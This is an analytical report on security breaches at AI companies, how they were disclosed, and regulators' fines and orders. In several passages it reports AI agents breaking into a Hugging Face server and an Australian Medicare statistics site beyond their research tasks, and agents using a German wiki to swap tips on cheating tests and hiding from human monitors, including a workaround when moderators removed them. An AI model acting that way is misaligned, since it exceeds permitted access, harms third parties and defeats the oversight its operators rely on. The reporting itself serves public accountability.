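It is unclear whether the AI Act required a report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also ran commands on a Hugging Face server, though in a version without the usual safeguards. Breach laws are even less likely to have required a report from OpenAI, because they place the duty on the organisation that held the data.

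### Eighty-three days before an email to Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

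OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The email therefore arrived 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for up to 54 of those days, which is believable given the number of runs it had to search. The delay over the other 29 days is much harder to excuse. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, so the website had remained vulnerable while OpenAI knew about the flaw and the agency did not. OpenAI may have wanted to check its findings first, but it could have asked the agency to start checking at the same time. A phone call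 would also have been safer than an email to a public inbox.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure took "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). He also raised the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to Hollingworth's headline.

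Australia's breach notification law would probably not have applied, because it covers personal information whose loss is likely to cause serious harm, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached any. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The German wiki

Anyone can edit DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site about programming, so OpenAI's agents did not have to break in. For about two months in 2026, they used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports about 17,000 posts, and *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) about 18,000.

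OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it and the Nightingale collective, a group of researchers, had published its findings. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but did not say when it had found out. The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site, and inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

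OpenAI said it had considered the episode a case of misalignment, in which a model fails to follow people's intentions, and similar to examples it had already published. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events. Its position is partly fair, since the agents stole nothing from the wiki. But the site's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. The moderators had an obvious interest in knowing whose software this was.

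Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. But the European Commission had received a report about the wiki by 7 September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission took the matter "very seriously". The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the press found out.

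Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to file a report. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents chatting on a dormant wiki is hard to call serious harm to property. The EU code makes it easier to report a doubtful case, because signatories accept that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it complies with California's law and the EU code. Neither the law nor the code has a category that clearly fits the wiki incident.

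On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events and that legislators should expand them.

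### What companies tell the public

Companies increasingly publish a page about a serious incident and update it as they learn more. Vercel, LiteLLM and Context.ai did this in 2026. Such a page is most useful if the company dates each change, because readers can then see what it knew and when. Other companies, such as DeepSeek and xAI, have said little or nothing about their incidents.

Many companies now explain the cause of a breach, at least in general terms, but they are more reluctant to name other businesses. Vercel named Context.ai, so Context.ai's other users could check their own accounts. OpenRouter did not name the three model hosts it dropped, and OpenAI called one affected service "Organization 1" in its August report. Withholding a name may be fair to a company that did nothing wrong, but that company's customers then cannot check whether the incident affected them.

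Companies less often disclose exactly how many people were affected. Cursor gave only an upper limit, Notion and OpenAI gave percentages, and Vercel gave no figures. A percentage helps a customer judge the chance of being affected, but it can make a large incident sound small, since one percent of ten million accounts is 100,000.

Bug bounties help a company learn about flaws, but they don't require it to tell anyone else. OpenAI paid both Hacktron's researchers and Uzonyi, and in each case the detailed public account came from the people who found the problem.

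Voluntary disclosure also makes open companies look worse than secretive ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of cases in which agents misbehaved, called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It took 21 of the cases from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI post. Anthropic may simply publish more, so these counts do not mean that its agents misbehave seven times as often. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not notice or report.

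### What "no evidence" means

Breach notices often state that there is "no evidence" of misuse. How reassuring this is depends on what the company could check. Suppose a storage bucket was public from January to June, and the company keeps access logs for only 30 days. If investigators find no unauthorized access in the June log, the company can truthfully report no evidence of misuse, even though it has no logs from the first five months. It could say the same if it had never turned on logging.

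Hugging Face said in its notice that it had "verified" that its published software was clean, which a company can do by comparing each package with a copy it trusts. For users' public models and datasets, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. OpenAI then reported in August that the agents had repurposed a public dataset on the site to store private data. Both companies' statements may be true, because the agents could have created that dataset themselves, but Hugging Face had also not finished investigating when it made its statement.

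Hugging Face's later timeline was more precise. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, Universal Time. These are the actions the company was "able to recover", so some may be missing.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote that its review found "no evidence" that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. This is better supported than most such statements because OpenAI could examine its own agent's activity, whereas the victim of an ordinary break-in cannot examine the intruder's. Services Australia still had to rely on OpenAI's description of the intrusion until it had studied the evidence OpenAI offered.

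A statement that there is "no evidence" of access is weakest when someone else holds the access records. The AI Incident Database describes a case in New South Wales in which the personal details of up to 3,000 applicants to a government housing programme ended up in ChatGPT. The state agency said it had found no evidence of external access. It could search the web for the data, but only OpenAI would have known who had opened the file on its systems.

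A company that wants readers to believe the phrase should state which records it examined, what period they cover and whether the intruder could have changed them. The last point matters because intruders sometimes reach the security tools. OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for its own monitoring software.

### When waiting is justified

A company sometimes has good reasons to delay disclosing a breach. If a flaw is still unfixed, an announcement may show other attackers where to look. OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a product that many companies use, so its maker needed time to prepare a fix. Police may also want to watch an intruder who doesn't know they have been detected. The SEC's rule lets the US attorney general postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

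Early statements can also be wrong. If Notion had relayed Fireworks' first account, it would have reassured people who had reason to worry. Customers also learn to ignore warnings from companies that report every suspicion.

Customers, however, can replace a stolen key only if they know about the theft, and thieves have tried some stolen keys within hours. Hugging Face quickly told users to replace their tokens, before it knew who had attacked it. It could do so because the advice didn't depend on who the attacker was.

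Most of the reasons for waiting concern the public announcement. They seldom justify a delay in telling the affected organisation, which can close the flaw and search its own logs without publishing anything. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about one of the flaws on 6 July, the day after OpenAI found the damage, but Services Australia waited at least 29 days for a similar email.

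## Regulators' penalties and orders after AI privacy failures

Regulators in several countries have penalised AI companies for privacy failures, but rarely for poor security. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT after the March 2023 bug and later fined OpenAI €15 million. Only €320,000 of that was for the bug, which OpenAI had not reported to the Garante. A court in Rome annulled the whole fine in March 2026 because the case should have gone to Ireland.

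### Italy's block and the conditions for lifting it

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users other people's chat titles and billing details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press. On 30 March it issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, where ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users.

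The inquiry soon went well beyond the bug. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) explains that the authority also suspected OpenAI of training on personal data without a legal basis, telling people too little about it, and failing to keep out children under 13. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice about training that also covered people who didn't use ChatGPT, and show users the link before they signed up;
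- let people object to the use of their data, and have false information about them corrected or deleted;
- base its training on consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with users;
- ask users their age, and introduce stronger age checks by 30 September;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante.

None of the conditions concerned the bug, which OpenAI had fixed on the day it was found.

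OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions due that month. It later hired the company Yoti to check ages using a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

The campaign caused the most trouble. OpenAI bought space in two newspapers for one day, gave an interview and published a web page. The Garante objected that OpenAI had done all this without its agreement. OpenAI then offered to run messages on radio and television, but the Garante still thought the campaign would reach too few people.

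### What the €15 million was for

The Garante published its decision on 20 December 2024. It had divided the fine as follows:

| Ground | What the Garante found | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen one for training before it launched ChatGPT | Part of €9 million |
| Information | The privacy policy was only in English, was hard to find before signing up and left out people who didn't use ChatGPT | Part of €9 million |
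| Age checks | There were none | Part of €9 million |
| Breach notification | OpenAI did not report the March 2023 bug to the Garante | €320,000 |
| Publicity campaign | OpenAI did not carry out the 2023 order properly | €5.68 million |

OpenAI had produced two documents to show that it had considered its legal basis. One was a draft from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and the other had no date. The company argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply with the GDPR before it processes personal data, whether or not its product succeeds.

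OpenAI had a better defence on the bug, which it had reported to Ireland's data protection authority on 23 March 2023, within the 72-hour limit. It assumed that the Irish authority would inform the other EU authorities. But OpenAI did not set up its Irish subsidiary until the next day. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, explains that a company with no base in the EU had to notify the authority of every EU country where the breach affected people.

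The Garante considered this violation minor. The bug might have affected 440 people in Italy, and OpenAI fixed it quickly and reported it, though to the wrong authority. The fine for the failed publicity campaign was almost 18 times as large as the fine for this violation.

No part of the fine was for poor security. The order's closing list of violations cites the GDPR's article on security, but this looks like a mistake, because the breakdown of the fine cites the article on notification instead.

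OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023 was $1.03 billion, or about €948 million. The fine was 1.58% of that, less than six days' revenue. For the most serious violations, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of revenue, which would have been about €38 million.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers, the first time it had used this power. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court. It said publicly that the decision undermined Italy's ambitions in AI (Gülen, 2024, *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT*).

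### Why the court annulled the fine

In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled both the fine and the campaign order. The court addressed only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which was about jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It did not address the others, including that the fine was unfair and that the GDPR did not yet apply when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

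Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where that base is. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024. The Garante had brought its charges 20 days earlier but did not reach a decision until November.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024. It had sent Ireland the ones that were continuing, such as ChatGPT's false statements about people. The court disagreed, citing guidance from the European Data Protection Board that an authority must hand over any case it has not yet decided. The judge added that under the Garante's distinction, a court would have to examine the violations before it could tell which authority had jurisdiction.

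The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante said in March that it would read the court's full reasoning before deciding whether to appeal, and no appeal ruling has become public since.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) argues that the one-stop shop concentrates power in one country and gives companies a reason to set up there. OpenAI is a poor example of gaming the rules, since it says it was already setting up the Irish company before the bug. But under the ruling, a company already facing charges can change its regulator by opening an office in another EU country before the decision.

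### South Korea's fine for the same bug

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won in July 2023, or $2,829 according to The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2024). The fine was only for failing to report the leak of users' personal information within 24 hours of learning of it, as Korean law required.

The commission also examined OpenAI's security and, after consulting technical experts, concluded that the company had not neglected the precautions normally expected of it. The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that the commission recommended improvements, including a review of OpenAI's systems. The commission also found faults unrelated to the bug, such as a privacy policy available only in English.

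The Korean fine should be compared with the €320,000 part of the Italian one, since both were for failing to notify the regulator. That part came to about €730 for each person in Italy who might have been affected, compared with about $4 per person in South Korea. The Garante took OpenAI's worldwide revenue into account, as the GDPR requires.

The Korean commission can be much harsher when it finds poor security. In May 2024 it fined Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, 15.1 billion won for a leak of about 65,000 users' data, according to The Korea Times' *Kakao fined record $11 mil. for leak* (2024). The case did not involve AI, but the fine was about 230,000 won per person, compared with about 5,000 won for OpenAI.

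### Fines for collection and missing age checks

Italy has also fined the makers of two companion chatbots. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. Users can treat Replika as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. According to the European Data Protection Board, Luka had no legal basis for processing users' data before February 2023, when the Garante blocked the app, and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also said minors could not use Replika but did nothing to check users' ages. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante fined the maker of Character.AI €158,000.

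Italy fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 for copying photographs of faces from the web to build a search tool. The offence was the collection itself, so better security would not have prevented it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) questions whether OpenAI deserved a fine almost as large as the one given to Clearview, a company widely criticised for mass surveillance.

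| Date | Authority | Company | Failure | Sanction or step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Italy | Clearview AI | Unlawful collection | €20 million | Unclear whether Clearview has paid |
| March 2023 | Italy | OpenAI | Suspected unlawful collection, poor information, no age checks | Temporary block | Suspended in April 2023 |
| July 2023 | South Korea | OpenAI | Late breach report | 3.6 million won | No appeal reported |
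| July 2023 | US Federal Trade Commission | OpenAI | Possible harm to consumers | Inquiry | No public outcome |
| November 2024 | Italy | OpenAI | Five grounds, including an unreported breach | €15 million and a publicity campaign | Annulled in March 2026 |
| April 2025 | Italy | Luka (Replika) | No legal basis, poor information, no age checks | €5 million and an order to comply | OpenAI-style court challenge reported, no public ruling |
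| May 2026 | Four Canadian regulators | OpenAI | Unlawful collection, poor information | Recommendations and dated commitments | Partly unresolved |
| July 2026 | Italy | Character.AI's maker | Handling of users' and minors' data | €158,000 | No appeal reported |
| August 2026 | Alabama | OpenAI | Possible deception of consumers | Subpoena | No public outcome |

None of the fines in the table was for weak security. One likely reason is that a regulator can find a missing age check by opening an account, but it has to examine a company's systems to prove that security was poor and show that the company should have done better. South Korea's regulator examined OpenAI's precautions and found them acceptable.

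### Inquiries in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency was looking into the company's use of public data and ChatGPT's false statements. The FTC also asked for OpenAI's advertisements and its claims about accuracy, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. More than three years later, no charges or settlement has become public. The FTC doesn't have to announce when it closes an inquiry, so this one may have ended without action.

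State attorneys general became more active in 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. In April, Florida began investigating OpenAI, including whether its data and technology could reach foreign adversaries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General opened an investigation into OpenAI over alleged harms* (2026). The investigation also covers a mass shooting and harm to children. In June, a group of states demanded records on user safety and data handling, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Multi-State Probe as Attorneys General Demand Records on User Safety* (2026).

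The states responded most directly to a security failure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 August, a multistate coalition of attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any complaints about safeguards or recommendations for more human monitoring. The coalition also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it showed that it could run them responsibly.

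Alabama then issued its own subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state is investigating possible violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. Such laws mainly concern how a business treats consumers, so they may not cover a break-in at another company. Alabama may have a stronger case if it can show that OpenAI misled its own users about safety.

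### Did the sanctions change anything?

The Cross-Border Data Forum article argues that Italy's temporary block achieved more than its fine. Within weeks of the block, OpenAI introduced a new privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. The fine produced no comparable change before the court annulled it.

The timing supports this argument, since OpenAI introduced its setting for keeping chats out of training on 25 April 2023, five days before the Garante's deadline. But business customers were also worried about training, as Samsung's case shows, and OpenAI had started drafting its privacy assessment in January. So although the block probably sped up the changes, the article's claim that none of them would have happened voluntarily is too strong.

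Ireland's regulator has also changed companies' plans without fining them. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the regulator went to court over X's use of public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

Orders work less well when a company ignores them or does the minimum. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator, the Garante, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and Berlin's regulator had to turn to Apple and Google. More than two years after blocking Replika, the Garante fined its developer, Luka, and found that the app's age checks were still deficient. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to obey an order, and more than a third of OpenAI's Italian fine was for disobeying one.

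Regulators' recommendations have had mixed results. In March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found national identity numbers in training data and recommended improvements to six AI companies, including OpenAI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies*. Two years later, the commission still found AI companies' privacy policies hard to find and read, according to the same newspaper's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*.

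In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it first trained ChatGPT. OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) mentions no fine. OpenAI had already retired the models concerned and begun masking names and phone numbers in training data. It also promised to make further changes within three or six months, and to report quarterly until it had made them all.

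The federal commissioner accepted this as a conditional solution. Alberta and British Columbia did not, because their laws require consent for data copied from websites, and OpenAI cannot obtain it.

Most of these changes concern what companies collect and what they tell people. OpenAI's new retention schedules in Canada also help with security, because an intruder cannot steal deleted data. So does its promise to protect old training datasets kept only for reference and to review regularly whether it still needs them.

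## How secure AI companies are, judged from these cases and from surveys

Most of the well-documented security failures at AI companies had ordinary causes, such as a missing password, a stolen login or a file that somebody forgot to remove. These cases do not show that AI companies are less secure than other software companies, because nobody has counted the breaches that stayed secret or the companies that never had one. The table compares twelve cases.

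| Case | Cause | Who found it | Time open | What outsiders could reach | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link, 2020–2023 | A link that gave too much access | Wiz | Almost three years | 38 terabytes of private files | Wiz and Microsoft |
| OpenAI's employee forum, 2023 | Intrusion, method unknown | OpenAI | Unknown | Discussions of research | The New York Times |
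| ChatGPT's cache bug, 2023 | Software bug | Users | Nine hours for billing details | Chat titles and billing details | Users |
| DeepSeek's database, 2025 | No password | Wiz | Unknown | More than a million log entries, including chats and keys | Wiz |
| Grok's share links, 2025 | Product design | X users | At least seven months | More than 370,000 chats | X users, then Forbes |
| Claude Code's source, 2026 | A debugging file left in a release | Chaofan Shou | Unclear | 512,000 lines of code | Shou |
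| Mercor, 2026 | A poisoned software library | Unknown | Unknown | Contractors' interviews and internal messages, judging by samples | Lapsus$ |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Stolen access token | The two companies | About two months | Vercel customers' keys | Vercel |
| OpenAI's code repository, 2026 | Outdated software and a login misconfiguration | Hacktron | Unknown, but fixed within 14 hours of the report | Most of OpenAI's code | Hacktron |
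| Hugging Face, 2026 | Flaws in software that processed datasets | Hugging Face | About four days | Credentials and private code | Hugging Face |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Misused credentials, then a cloud provider | Fireworks | Unknown | Customers' chats, keys and billing records | Fireworks |
| 302.ai, 2026 | Public storage bucket | Cybernews | Unknown | 17.6 million files | Cybernews |

### Simple mistakes and skilled attacks

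Six of the twelve cases involved no intruder. Microsoft, DeepSeek and 302.ai left stored data open, Anthropic published its own file, xAI designed a share button that made chats searchable, and a bug mixed up ChatGPT users' data.

Three of the six intrusions clearly took skill. The attackers who reached Mercor first poisoned a security scanner, then a library whose makers used that scanner. Hacktron's researchers had to get past a memory defence on OpenAI's forum, and OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. The intruder at Vercel moved fast, but got in largely through common malware and an employee's click on "Allow All". Nobody has explained publicly how intruders got into OpenAI's employee forum or obtained Fireworks' credentials.

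An ordinary control would probably have prevented eight of the twelve cases, or kept them small:

- a password on DeepSeek's database, and a private setting on 302.ai's bucket;
- an early expiry date on Microsoft's link;
- a check of Claude Code's files before release;
- an instruction to search engines to leave out Grok's shared chats;
- a few days' wait before installing a new version of LiteLLM, in Mercor's case;
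- an administrator's approval for outside apps at Vercel;
- a correct configuration of OpenAI's employee login.

This count relies on hindsight. Once people know how a failure happened, they can nearly always name a setting that would have stopped it, but a company has thousands of settings to get right beforehand. The totals also depend on which cases are included. Adding more companion apps would raise the share of simple mistakes, and adding the TanStack attack would raise the share of skilled attacks.

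Outsiders found seven of the twelve problems. Only Vercel, Hugging Face and Fireworks told the public before anyone else did and without being prompted. All three had customers or users who needed to replace keys, so they could hardly have kept the problems secret for long.

### The missing denominator

A breach rate is the number of companies that had a breach divided by the number that could have had one. A list of cases gives only an incomplete count of the companies that had a breach.

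Suppose reporters and researchers closely watch 50 well-known AI companies and learn of ten breaches, each at a different company. They also learn of ten among 5,000 obscure companies, again each at a different one. The known rates are 20% and 0.2%, so the well-known companies appear 100 times as likely to have had a breach. But if outsiders heard about every breach in the well-known group and only one in 100 in the obscure group, then 1,000 obscure companies had a breach, and the true rate is 20% in both groups. If they heard about only one in 200, the same 20 known breaches would mean that the obscure companies were twice as likely to have had one.

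OpenAI belongs with the 50 companies in this example, and the makers of most chatbot apps belong with the 5,000. Nobody knows what share of breaches outsiders actually hear about in either group.

### What pushes the count up or down

Public attention can raise the number of reported incidents even if AI companies are no less secure than before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes this problem in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from press reports and volunteers' submissions. It also describes the opposite problem, in which incidents go unreported because they have become routine and journalists have lost interest. According to the proposal, underreporting probably has a much larger effect.

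Security researchers also skew the count. A firm that sells scanning tools gets more publicity for finding an open database at DeepSeek than for finding one at an unknown company, so it has reason to check well-known companies first. Scanning also can't detect the use of a stolen login, which looks like normal access.

Companies that are open about their security failures appear in these cases more often than secretive ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, got its largest block of records from a single independent research site, so its count depends heavily on what that site chose to publish. The registry also gives each event one record, however many victims it had, and rarely includes cases in which controls worked.

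Incident totals also depend on what is counted. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026, so counting reports instead of incidents would give a total four times as high. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a collection of 7,714 "incidents", of which 6,639 had a usable label. About 95% of the labelled ones came from public registers of software flaws. Attackers may never have used these flaws, so the collection is mostly a list of ways a breach could happen.

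*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing a method from epidemiology. A raw count of incidents depends on how willing people are to report them, how much AI is in use, and how much harm is done per use. The paper recommends estimating use and harm separately and comparing the trends. For example, if known chat leaks doubled in a year while chatbot use tripled, leaks per conversation would have fallen by a third. This works only if reporting habits stay about the same, which is doubtful for 2026, when OpenAI, for one, began publishing many cases of its agents' misbehaviour.

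### What companies tell investors

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with companies' own disclosures, using 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, they could check filings from before and after the incident. Two language models did most of the labelling, and their labels closely matched a human's on a sample.

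Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings for investors. The study did not check notices on companies' websites, so companies may have disclosed other incidents there. The incidents also include harms of every kind, including car crashes and discrimination. For more than half of the privacy incidents, the company's filings never mentioned that type of risk, before or after the incident. Filings were more likely to mention the risk of security flaws, probably because investors care more about them.

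The study could not include private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents linked to it than any listed company except Alphabet. Investors' filings therefore leave out much of the industry that this record covers.

### What the large breach surveys measure

The Ponemon Institute conducts a yearly study of breach costs, which IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of them had a breach targeting AI models or applications, up from 13% in IBM (2025).

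Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the 20% is a share of breached organisations and doesn't measure the chance of having one. Most of them presumably use AI rather than develop it. The increase may simply reflect wider use, since a company with more AI tools gives attackers more targets.

The study is more useful on causes. The most common were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). Attackers mostly got in through the software around the model, as they did at OpenAI, Vercel and Fireworks.

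The press gave more attention to the figure in the title of Joos (2026), *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, which suggests that missing controls explain the breaches. But ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* adds that only 40% of organisations in the study used access controls on their AI. If both figures use the same definition, about half of the companies without an AI breach also lacked the controls. The difference between 92% and about half still suggests that controls help, but much less strongly than the headline does.

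Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, bases its annual report on a much larger set of cases. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon's report has useful figures on employees' use of AI, but its headline results do not cover companies that make AI separately.

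Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announced that employees' use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45%. That seems to misdescribe the report. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes it as saying that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", so the figure would include approved tools. The material that staff most often submitted to outside AI models was source code, which two Samsung employees had also pasted into ChatGPT.

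### How outsiders grade AI companies

Ratings of AI companies are better evidence of how secure these companies are, because they start with a list of companies rather than a list of breaches. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that 65% of the companies it examined from the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms, had leaked working secrets on GitHub. Wiz did not run the same scan on other start-ups, so the figure doesn't show whether AI companies leak secrets more often than they do.

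The news site Cybernews runs the Business Digital Index, which grades companies using outside scans of their systems and the reputation of internet addresses. These methods can reveal traces such as leaked logins, but not what an intruder did inside. According to TechRound, half of ten leading model developers got an A, while OpenAI got a D and Inflection AI an F. Half of the ten also had documented breaches. Tech.co's *Study* repeats the index's claim that OpenAI alone had been breached 1,140 times, but these are more likely to be traces like leaked logins than separate intrusions like those in the table. Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025) gives the index's figure for the share of AI tools breached as 85% in its headline and nearly 90% in its text.

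The nearest thing to a baseline is SecurityScorecard's *Analysis of the Cyber Security Ratings of the Top 150 Technology Vendors* (2024), which covers large technology companies, chosen by mapping which suppliers about 12 million organisations used. SecurityScorecard announced that 41% of the 150 had at least one compromised device in the previous year. One infected laptop is enough to count, which is a lower bar than a documented breach, and most of these companies are older and larger than an AI start-up. Comparing this figure with the five of ten model developers gives no sign that AI companies are far less secure than other technology companies, but ten is too few to rule it out.

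In 2026 Cybernews also ranked 500 AI companies from 36 countries for trustworthiness. The companies averaged 32 out of 100 for security, by far the lowest of the four categories, according to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*. But the security score depends only on whether a company has a bug bounty, a certificate under one of two common standards, and a web page about security. ContentGrip's *Cybernews ranks 500 AI firms on trust, exposing gaps in data disclosure* explains that the ranking is based on public documents, not companies' actual practice. Security counts for 20% of the total score and public reviews for 35%.

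Lovable ranked in the top ten, although security firms had already repeatedly found exposed data in apps made with its tools. This is a good reason not to use the ranking to predict leaks. ContentGrip also notes that two of the ranking's four advisory board members work for the company that owns Cybernews.

### Are AI companies unusually careless?

The evidence that AI companies are careless starts with the eight failures that ordinary controls would probably have prevented. OpenAI's staff had also warned for years that too many employees could see too much. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only 64% of 264 AI vendors offered a channel for reporting flaws. When Wiz tried to report the leaked secrets, almost half of its messages failed to arrive or got no reply.

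But older companies outside AI make the same mistakes. Apple published its App Store website with the debugging files still active, and Kakao leaked the data of about 65,000 people. Developers were leaving Firebase databases open long before most people had heard of vibe coding. After the ChatGPT bug, South Korea's regulator also found no neglect in OpenAI's precautions.

The evidence supports calling many individual AI companies careless, including DeepSeek and 302.ai, but not calling the industry unusually careless. A fair comparison would use the same tools to scan AI start-ups and other start-ups of the same age and size, and none of these surveys does that.

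### Common mistakes with more sensitive data

A second possibility is that AI companies make about as many mistakes as other fast-growing software companies, but their mistakes do more harm because of the data they hold.

The causes fit this explanation. Suppliers or their software were involved in four of the twelve cases (Mercor, Vercel, OpenAI's repository and Fireworks), while Verizon puts the share of breaches involving third parties at 48% across all industries. The two figures are based on different definitions, but AI companies do not stand out. Rapid growth may also help explain some cases, such as DeepSeek and Moltbook.

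The evidence that AI companies hold unusually sensitive data is stronger. They store intimate conversations and keys to their customers' other systems, and an intruder would seldom find either at an ordinary online shop.

This explanation is the best supported of the three, but it understates the companies' responsibility if it implies that they cannot avoid holding the sensitive data. 302.ai, for example, kept prompts and answers in its logs, although it did not need them for billing. Microsoft's AI researchers worked for a large, experienced company, so they could not use rapid growth as an excuse.

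### Have the leading labs improved?

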